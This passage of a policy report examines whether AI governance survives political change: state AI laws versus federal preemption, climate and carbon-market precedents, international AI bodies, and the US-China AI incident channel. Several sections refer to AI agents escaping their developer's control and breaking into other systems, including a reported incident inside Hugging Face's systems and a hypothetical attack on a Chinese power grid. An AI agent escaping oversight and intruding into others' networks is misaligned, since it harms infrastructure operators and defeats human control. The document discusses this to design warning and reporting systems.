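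Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* lists the task force's main arguments: that state laws interfere with commerce between states, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise unlawful. The task force cannot cancel state laws itself, and Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts it with airline deregulation, in which Congress barred states from controlling prices and routes.

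The order's effects on states have been mixed. New York enacted the RAISE Act despite it. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's planned review of onerous state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after being sued, before any judge ruled on the case. The original law aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case. xAI argued that the law would force it to change what its chatbot says and would reach far beyond Colorado (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). The governor signed the replacement in May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said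 the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Colorado's retreat does not show that SB 53 would be struck down in court, because Colorado's governor already had doubts about his state's law and SB 53 does not tell companies what their models may say. But SB 53 does require companies to publish information, and a company could argue that this violates its freedom of speech. The argument that a state law improperly regulates conduct in other states has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers elsewhere must raise pigs if they want to sell pork to Californians.

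Congress may yet decide whether states can regulate AI. In March 2026 the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. States could still regulate how people use it.

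Their draft would replace the state rules with federal duties that are stricter in some ways. Large developers would have to hire independent auditors every six months and could pay up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules. The federal testing institute would receive $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is about ten times its current annual budget. But the audits and the ban on state rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

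The draft's authors later split it into separate bills, one of which, the FRONTIER Act, contains the rules on catastrophic risks. Trahan's office said the act would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and states be allowed to keep stricter rules. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the change.

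Technology companies want one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports their argument that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. This argument is weaker against laws on catastrophic risk, because those laws mostly cover very large developers and already resemble one another. A stronger argument for a federal law is that it could give regulators access to classified information and testing staff that no state has.

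A federal law that sets minimum standards would be more durable protection than one that replaces state laws. If a later Congress repealed the federal minimum or let it expire, the state laws would still apply. If the federal law had replaced them, states would have to start again, perhaps after their enforcement offices had closed.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or court ruling had overridden the state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they will lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto what they pass. A deadlock in Washington would leave the state laws in force.

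State laws can also be affected by changes of government. California will have a new governor in January 2027, since Newsom could not run for a third term. Some signs suggest that state AI safety laws could survive a change of party. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on AI transparency, including California's and New York's, and found that Democrats had proposed four, Republicans four, and members of both parties one. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

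### What states achieved on climate

States have tried to make up for a federal withdrawal before. On 1 June 2017, the day Trump said the US would leave the Paris climate agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance. Its members promised to meet their share of the American target under the agreement, which was to cut emissions 26% to 28% below the 2005 level by 2025. Within three years about two dozen governors had joined, whose states held more than half the country's population.

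The alliance has outlasted two changes of president, including Trump's return to office in 2025, but its membership has depended on who governs each state. Montana left in 2021 and Nevada in 2023, both within months of a Republican governor replacing a Democrat. The alliance survived because most of its members stayed, whereas an agreement between only two governments would end if either left.

The evidence on emissions is less impressive. By the alliance's own count, members' net emissions in 2022 were about 19% below the 2005 level. National emissions, which include those of states that made no such promise, fell by about 17%. Much of both declines came from cheap natural gas replacing coal, and many alliance states already had ambitious climate policies before 2017. The difference between the two figures therefore does not measure the alliance's effect, but it suggests that the effect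 was not large.

Binding programmes within states did more. Since 2009 a group of northeastern states has capped emissions from power plants and made the plants buy permits for each ton. The economists Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff estimated in 2015 that power-sector emissions in those states would have been about 24% higher without the programme. Later work by Harrison Fell and Maniloff found that power plants in nearby states without a cap produced more electricity, which offset some of the reduction.

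AI laws are less exposed to this problem. A power company can buy electricity from a plant across the state line, but an AI company cannot easily escape SB 53 by training its model in Texas, because the duties fall on the developer, not the data centre. Open-weight models are a more serious gap, because users can download one from a developer that ignores the law, just as buyers could turn to power plants outside the cap.

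### The carbon market that California shares with Quebec

California and Quebec each limit emissions and require large polluters to hold a permit for every ton they emit. In 2014 they linked their permit markets, so a company in Quebec can use a permit issued in California, and they hold auctions together. Each government depends on the other to measure emissions accurately, because a weak system on one side would make permits worth less on both.

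The link between California's and Quebec's carbon markets survived two changes of party in Quebec and a new governor in California, but Ontario left within a year of joining. It joined on 1 January 2018, and Doug Ford won that June's provincial election after promising to scrap the province's carbon market. He ended trading within days of taking office. California and Quebec blocked transfers from Ontario to protect their own companies' permits, and kept their joint market running.

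In 2019, the Trump administration asked a federal court to strike down the link. Its main arguments were constitutional. A state may not make a treaty or alliance, and it needs Congress's consent for an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. The president and Congress also have the main responsibility for foreign policy, so a state may not interfere with it.

California won in 2020. The judge found that the link was not a treaty of the kind the Constitution bans, and that it did not need Congress's consent because each side kept its own law and could change it or leave. The federal government also failed to identify a clear foreign policy that the market obstructed. It appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the case in 2021, so no higher court has decided the question and a later administration could try again. In an April 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to look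 for ways to stop state climate laws and criticised California's emissions cap.

The features that made the link legal also made it easy to leave. A stricter agreement might have kept Ontario in the market longer, but it would have looked much more like a treaty. States that want to work with foreign governments on AI face the same choice.

California's emissions fell to their 1990 level in 2016, four years before its target date. The carbon market was probably only partly responsible. For years it had more permits than companies needed, while separate rules on renewable power and vehicles forced reductions regardless of permit prices. California and Quebec kept their linked market working, which is a clearer success than any large cut in emissions the link may have caused.

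California has had less success when Congress opposed it. For decades federal law let the state set stricter vehicle standards than the rest of the country if it obtained a waiver. In May 2025 Congress passed resolutions cancelling three of those waivers, and Trump signed them in June. California's AI law, SB 53, would be similarly exposed, since by its own terms it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

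### Joint work or parallel laws?

Most state action on AI is parallel regulation. California and New York wrote similar laws, and foreign governments can read what companies publish under them, but the laws don't require governments to work together. A closer equivalent of the Quebec link would be a regulator in one country accepting an audit done for a regulator in another, or the two exchanging incident reports.

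Existing state laws allow some sharing of incident reports with foreign governments. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the law does not require these to be American. California's law lists only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, so a foreign partner might have to wait for the annual summary, which leaves out company names. The German Marshall Fund suggests that European officials deal directly with the state offices that enforce these laws. A short memorandum on a common reporting form would be a sensible start, and the ruling on Quebec suggests that it would be legal if either side could leave freely.

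A future presidential agreement could narrow this freedom. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because the law interfered with agreements the president had made to settle claims on those policies. If a president promised another country to keep reports of AI accidents confidential, the Justice Department could cite that case to challenge a state law requiring their disclosure.

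States cannot replace the national government in several areas that matter for severe risks. They have no foreign intelligence services to find out what a rival is building. The Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips, and only federal agencies can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons. Fiefia, who opposes broad limits on state AI laws, still wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

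Crisis warning is the hardest task to move to the states. The agents inside Hugging Face's systems were active for about two and a half days. A company with 15 days to report to California, or even 72 hours to report to New York, could report on time after such an attack had ended. If agents were attacking a Chinese power grid, California's emergency office could tell Washington, but it has no established line to Beijing, so the warning would have to go through the two national governments.

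## Do international bodies survive when a major power steps back?

International bodies usually survive when a major power leaves or refuses to take part, and the AI bodies have done so since Trump returned to office. In 2026 the UN's new scientific panel published its first findings even though the United States had voted against the panel, and governments held a fourth AI summit. But some of these bodies now pay much less attention to severe risks. They also can't make American companies hand over their most advanced models for testing, and probably no one can without the US government's help.

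### What happens when a member leaves

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examines whether exits end organisations, using data on 532 intergovernmental organisations from 1909 to 2014. It counts an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, dissolved its secretariat or held no full meeting for ten years, but not if it merged or had a successor. By that definition, 136 died.

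They used the same kind of survival analysis that Nyarko applied to American agreements. In the year after any member announced its exit, an organisation's estimated risk of dying was about 1.6 times the usual level (the coefficient is 0.455, and *e*^0.455 ≈ 1.6). The increase is not statistically significant, and they conclude that exits do not generally kill organisations. But their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 6 times the usual risk, so the study can't rule out a large effect.

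There are good reasons to expect a country's departure to have a small effect on an international body. Most members are replaceable, and a country often leaves because it disagrees with the others, so the remaining members may find it easier to agree. Japan announced in 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission, after lobbying for years to end the ban on commercial whaling. The remaining members were more united against whaling.

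The exit of a founding member is more dangerous, raising an organisation's estimated risk of death to about 5.3 times the usual level (*e*^1.664). For an organisation with the average 0.7% chance of dying in a given year in the data, the chance would rise to about 3.7% after a founder announced its exit. This estimate is also imprecise, with a range from about 1.4 to 20 times, because only about 7% of the deaths followed any withdrawal. Sometimes the exit was a symptom of the organisation's decline. Founders left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, because the Cold War was ending, and the alliance would have collapsed anyway.

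The exit of an economically powerful member was instead associated with a lower risk that the organisation would die. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate a risk of almost zero in the following year, probably because no organisation in the data died that soon after such an exit. Five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member died later. The United States announced its exit from twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. All twelve survived, and the country later rejoined six.

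A powerful member's exit can force an organisation to reform. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the 1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money, but the United States did not return.

Organisations that depend on controlling a product are more fragile. The International Bauxite Association represented countries that mine bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's supply, announced its exit in 1991, and the association was defunct by 1997.

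An organisation that tried to limit advanced AI would have a similar problem. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Without the United States, such an organisation would lack a far larger share of the industry than the bauxite association lost. A body that only publishes evidence about AI would be much less exposed to the loss of a major power.

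### Which AI bodies could a major power leave?

Few AI bodies are formal enough to count in this study, and some have no membership that a government could give up.

| Body | Task | Members | United States | China | Main recent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence on AI | 40 experts from 37 countries | Voted against it in 2026 | Favours a leading role for the UN | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
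| UN Global Dialogue | Discuss AI governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Sent a White House adviser | Takes an active part in UN talks | Co-chairs' summary, September 2026 |
| AI summits | Set by each host | No fixed membership | Refused the Paris statement, signed the New Delhi one | Signed at Bletchley and Paris | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
| OECD reporting framework | Publish companies' accounts of how they manage risks | Companies that volunteer | Supported the underlying code under Biden | Outside the OECD and G7 | Updated framework, May 2026 |
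| Council of Europe convention | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Countries in and beyond Europe | Signed under Biden | Outside | Treaty text, open for signature since 2024 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Promote human-centred AI | Governments, with outside experts | Joined under Trump in 2020 | Outside | Council meeting, February 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Share AI technology and skills | 29 signatories | Outside | Founder | Founding agreement, July 2026 |

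An international body without formal members is hard to end through withdrawal, but governments can also easily ignore it because they can stay away without breaking a promise or giving notice.

### The UN went ahead without American support

The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel in February 2026. The panel already existed, so the vote was probably to confirm its members. The same month, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*).

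American opposition did not stop the panel. Its members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, which included only findings with broad scientific consensus. They concluded that there are few ways to control highly autonomous AI systems. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reported that they also found most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. A fuller report is due in 2027.

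The panel can do its job without the United States because it assesses existing evidence and needs no government's permission to publish. It makes no policy recommendations because its co-chairs believed that doing so would politicise its work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July meeting of policy experts where some participants said the report had extended the UN's discussion of AI beyond helping poorer countries to include safety and security.

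The panel still has weaknesses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy against scientific credibility. The vote on its members gives the UN panel more political standing than the *International AI Safety Report*, but it also gives governments a way to pressure the panel. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so an attack on his credibility would hurt both. Panel members serve three-year terms, which should end in early 2029, soon after the next American president takes office.

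The Global Dialogue is less focused on safety. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes a mandate that covers digital divides, human rights and open-source development as well as safe AI, and an annual meeting of at most two days. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The American speaker, an adviser at the White House science office, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

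The United States was not the only reason the Dialogue gave limited attention to severe risks. Many governments there seem to worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers received before the session, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs' summary begins with AI's promise for development and the unequal access to computing power and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

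The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country gives a forum like the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. The Dialogue's second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that it has no mandate to meet after that, so governments will soon have to decide whether to keep it.

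### The summits changed with their hosts

The AI summits have no secretariat or permanent agenda, so each host can choose the focus. Britain made severe risks the subject of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. South Korea added innovation and inclusion at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but kept safety prominent. Sixteen companies promised there to publish plans for managing severe risks.

The emphasis moved to economic opportunity at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where France promoted AI investments worth more than 100 billion euros. India called the New Delhi meeting in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit, and it offered 700 sessions on subjects from safety to the future of work. Kratsios welcomed the fact that "safety" had disappeared from the summit's name as evidence that the international discussion had moved on.

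These changes partly reflect what each host wanted. France hoped to attract money for its own AI industry, and India wanted developing countries to have a larger share of the technology's benefits. The summits had never had an agreed safety programme that bound the next host, so neither country had to persuade the others to abandon one.

The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi declaration. Its return suggests that summit organizers can win back an unwilling power by asking less of it. But its return did not restore the work on severe risks that governments had begun at Bletchley, so counting signatures alone would overstate the recovery.

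The summits have therefore continued, but they do less of their original work. Some of that work goes on in the *International AI Safety Report* and the network of safety institutes. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. A host that cares about severe risks could make them the main focus again without a treaty or a vote, though the following host could remove them just as easily.

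### Company reports and a European treaty

The OECD's reporting framework grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023. Companies that develop advanced AI voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test their models and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The framework has outlasted much of the political support for it. Kraus notes that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas, a description that fits the G7 code behind the framework. In May 2026 officials updated the framework alongside a meeting of G7 technology ministers. But when the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, the next month, their statements did not mention it, though they had invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch.

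Because a reporting system costs little and companies supply the content, officials can keep it going when leaders lose interest. Relying on companies for the content also makes the reports weak evidence about safety, since a company can describe its precautions in a flattering way and nobody has to test whether they work. The framework may be more useful for setting common terms, and its supporters are now encouraging companies to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents.

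The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but it requires little of the companies that build advanced AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how. This flexibility partly reflects the exemptions that the Biden administration sought before signing.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs only five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members, so the United States can't block it. A country takes on the convention's main duties only when it ratifies, and Trump could therefore leave Biden's signature in place and do nothing. Even ratifying would not require the United States to make companies submit their models for testing.

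### China's own organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with a provisional headquarters in the city. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to share AI and build their own skills, and contrast it with exclusive Western clubs.

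The organisation still has limited support. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at their July meeting noted no Western signatories and few African ones, and described the launch as mainly about appearances. Some thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

With a secretariat and a permanent membership, China's organisation could eventually be harder to dissolve than the AI summits. But it would depend heavily on China as its founder, host and main source of technology. The higher risk to organisations whose founders leave would apply here if China left, though Beijing has good reason to stay for now. It is unclear whether the organisation will do any safety work. The action plan China released at the conference lists security among eight areas of cooperation, but much of it concerns computing and development.

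The United States has its own group of partners, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. At the group's second summit, in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the American official Jacob Helberg as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". So although the United States rejects global governance of AI, it is still building international institutions, but for trade and technology rather than safety.

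### Can rivalry keep a power inside?

The Global Partnership on AI began in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, which promised to support responsible and human-centred AI. The first Trump administration was reluctant to join and did so only after deciding that the partnership would help reduce China's influence, according to Just Security's *The AI Presidency*. Biden rejoined UNESCO in 2023 partly for a similar reason.

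The Global Partnership on AI has survived two changes of American president. It became part of the OECD's AI work in 2024, and its council of ministers and officials, chaired by Singapore and South Korea, still met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (GPAI (2026)). Kratsios rejected global AI governance in the same city that day.

Rivalry with China helps only some kinds of international body. China was outside the Global Partnership, so the United States could join and help its allies shape AI principles without Chinese influence. China is an active member of the UN, where American absence gives Beijing more room to present itself as a leader. Biden's reasoning on UNESCO suggests that a government worried mainly about Chinese influence might have sent a senior official to the UN's Global Dialogue. The Trump administration instead chose to oppose the forum and build Pax Silica.

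A power that joins a body to limit its rival may care little about the body's purpose. The United States could attend every meeting of a safety organisation and use its influence to stop China from setting the rules, without supporting a single joint test. Rivalry is therefore more likely to keep a country in an organisation than to make it cooperate. Staying a member still has some value, since a later government that wants to do more won't have to apply again.

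### Even the EU AI Act bent

The EU's AI Act is the most durable of these arrangements. It applies directly in all 27 member countries, so a new government in one of them cannot repeal it. The European Commission must propose any amendment, and the European Parliament must approve it along with at least 55% of member governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An election in France or Germany can still shift the vote among member governments.

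The EU AI Act doesn't need American membership or consent. An American company that wants to sell its models in Europe has to follow European rules, whoever is president. This is an advantage over the UN bodies and the summits, which can't impose rules on companies.

Yet in 2026 the EU amended the act before many of its duties had begun. The changes, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, in many cases from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies and some European governments had asked for lighter rules. Kraus reports that the Trump administration had also lobbied against implementing the act, and in February 2025 Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harmed American companies.

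There was also a practical reason for delay. European standards bodies approved the first of the act's supporting technical standards only in summer 2026, just as the high-risk rules were due to start. Detailed duties would have been hard to enforce before companies knew how to meet them.

The delay did less damage to cooperation on severe risks than it might seem. The act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The high-risk rules remain law but start later. By contrast, no such duties remained after Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

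European legislators have shown that they will change the EU's AI Act under pressure. If European companies fall further behind, or the United States carries out its tariff threats, a majority could next weaken the rules for powerful models. Amending the act is slower and more public than issuing an executive order, which gives opponents time to organise.

### Can a safety body work without the United States?

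UN Secretary-General António Guterres has told governments "Do not wait" to agree on common rules for AI. History gives him some support, since many international organisations kept working after a powerful member left. A government that opposes a body's purpose can do more harm inside it than outside, for example by blocking every useful decision in a body that works by consensus. Governments that wait for American approval may also have no experienced staff or tested procedures when a more willing president takes office.

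The opposing view is that an international body cannot deliver safety without the country where the leading developers are based. Other countries can't replace access to unreleased American models, or the power to order an American company to stop a dangerous training run. Money is a smaller problem, because other governments can replace American contributions to a small AI body much more easily than they could replace a quarter of a large UN agency's budget. The experts who met in July doubted that the UN could produce much of substance on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

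Whether international cooperation on AI safety survives when a major power steps back depends on the task. The UN panel can assess published evidence without American support, and safety institutes elsewhere can test open-weight models, including the leading Chinese ones. The EU can also set conditions for selling AI in its large market. That power is limited because a company can keep a product out of Europe, as Just Security says Meta and X have done, or use a dangerous model inside its own American offices without selling it.

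Testing models before release is harder to arrange without the US government. Companies can volunteer their models, but the government can stop them, as it did in 2026 when it blocked testers from other countries. An international limit on training would be the least realistic task for a body without the United States, because American companies could keep training.

It therefore makes sense for willing governments to proceed with evidence, shared test methods and market rules, while keeping a place open for the United States. The United States has returned to international bodies before, which suggests that keeping a place open is worthwhile. But these governments would need to protect the safety work while they wait. The New Delhi summit regained an American signature after its organisers had made severe risks less central, and another body could easily make the same concession.

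## How durable is the channel between the United States and China?

The AI talks between Washington and Beijing have lapsed once, and the American government that revived them had earlier dismissed worries about AI safety. The talks have produced little so far. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 has no public rules or staff, and the talks behind it also cover a fragile trade truce. Older crisis lines have a mixed record. The direct link between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 and outlasted the Soviet Union, but Beijing cancelled several military contacts with Washington in 2022 even though neither country had changed governments.

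### The talks under Biden

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, but they did not commit to any result from those talks.

On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House and State Department met in Geneva with a Chinese delegation under the foreign ministry. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. That August, Beijing said a second round of talks would follow at an appropriate time, but none took place before Biden left office.

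Biden and Xi put one commitment in writing. After they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments said in their summaries that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is narrow, since either military can still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, advise commanders or pick conventional targets. Neither side can check what the other has built into its command systems. The commitment also required little change, because neither government had proposed letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon. That is probably why it has caused no trouble since. The Trump administration has neither renounced it nor visibly built on it.

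The two governments held no AI talks in 2025, although their nuclear statement did not lapse. A new American president took office that year, and a trade war followed. The change of government can't fully explain the lapse in talks, because they had already stalled during Biden's last eight months. Chinese and Western scientists kept meeting in the meantime.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to a dialogue on AI between their governments. The first round took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the round, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

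Cooperation therefore recovered under a new arrangement, with economic officials replacing the diplomats and security officials who had met in Geneva. Bessent and He can reach their leaders quickly, which helps. But they also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, so a dispute over either could stop the AI talks too.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results on 25 and 26 September. The White House said the two countries had "established" a dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the Chinese version, which ChinaTechNews quotes, they had agreed on establishing it and would meet next "in November". Only the American wording allowed for a meeting before November.

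They also disagreed about terminology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but that China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording. The disagreement matters because the two governments may also have different ideas of what the dialogue is for. A Chinese spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so it probably sees talks with Beijing as an alternative to UN rules rather than a supplement.

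Bessent set out the American aims in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Exchanging test methods is more ambitious than a warning line because sharing them with a rival carries risks.

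Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the unwritten understanding on military AI. The Straits Times quotes him describing it both as a rule that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as a rule that no "major military operation" begins without a human. A drone that chose its own target mid-battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

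The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement, but it is easier to abandon. Both governments put the Lima statement in writing, whereas a later American president could interpret the Shenzhen promise narrowly or deny that it existed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make.

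### Did the November round take place?

UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of AI talks for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the talks as due that month. No account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so officials may have postponed it or met without announcing it. Or they may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, which is how The Korea Times had understood the American announcement in September.

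A short delay would not be serious, because in September the two sides agreed only to meet again in the last quarter of the year, according to UDN. But if they met in secret, they have lost some of the benefit, because other governments and AI companies can't prepare for a warning system whose terms they don't know.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), and China's ambassador in Seoul called the visit highly likely in The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw Miami as a setting for the two leaders to meet. So any progress on AI is more likely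 to come from their private talks than from the G20 itself. Neither government appears to have announced an AI item for Miami, and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, will also take up their time.

### What a working incident channel needs

If AI agents escaped their developer's control in California and broke into a power company in China, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and have to decide within hours whether the US government had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate, and an incident channel is supposed to give them a way to do that.

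**The government has to hear about the incident first.** Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Only parts of such systems exist. California has a reporting law for AI developers and New York's takes effect in January, but no federal law requires this. A 2022 federal law directs officials to require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within an hour in the most urgent cases.

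These cybersecurity rules mainly apply to organisations whose own systems have been harmed. A developer whose agents have escaped but not yet damaged anything may have no duty to tell either government. The warning could come too late if it comes only when a victim reports a break-in.

**The two governments also need a threshold for notifying each other.** When they announced the channel, Berkowitz pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would qualify. Triolo suggests a low threshold, under which it could be enough for an AI agent to access a website or other internet resource in the other country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July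 instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have.

A low threshold for using the channel gives officials practice and helps them spot patterns early, but important messages could get lost among routine ones. With a high threshold, the line stays clear for emergencies, but officials may have to use it for the first time during one. Before the September summit, the governments had discussed a system for incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). That suggests a fairly high threshold, but "national security" covers very different things in Washington and Beijing.

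Beijing seems to want detailed rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, says that the November talks should settle how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly. It also calls for consequences for a government that fails to report. The Trump administration would probably resist such penalties, given its dislike of international rules. Without them, a government could keep quiet about an embarrassing accident.

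The channel also needs named staff, and neither government has announced any. Bessent and He can agree on a policy, but other people would have to examine the computer logs. Triolo proposes giving such work to technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The American testing institute has suitable engineers, while China has no single equivalent and works through a network of research institutes. Permanent staff would be more likely than a Treasury secretary to remain after an election.

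**Protecting sensitive information** may be the hardest requirement. A warning that agents escaped through a software flaw shows a rival where the flaw is, and a full account of what they did could reveal the abilities of an unreleased model. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods but that its durability depends on how the governments protect such information. The governments have published no rules for doing so.

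A standard message could help. The sender might identify the affected systems, explain how to recognise the agents' activity and say what it is doing to stop them, without describing the model. The receiving government may still doubt the message, because a country that had launched a deliberate attack could send the same one to claim an accident. Investigators would have to compare the message with evidence in their own networks, which again requires technical staff.

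### Friendship at the top, chip controls underneath

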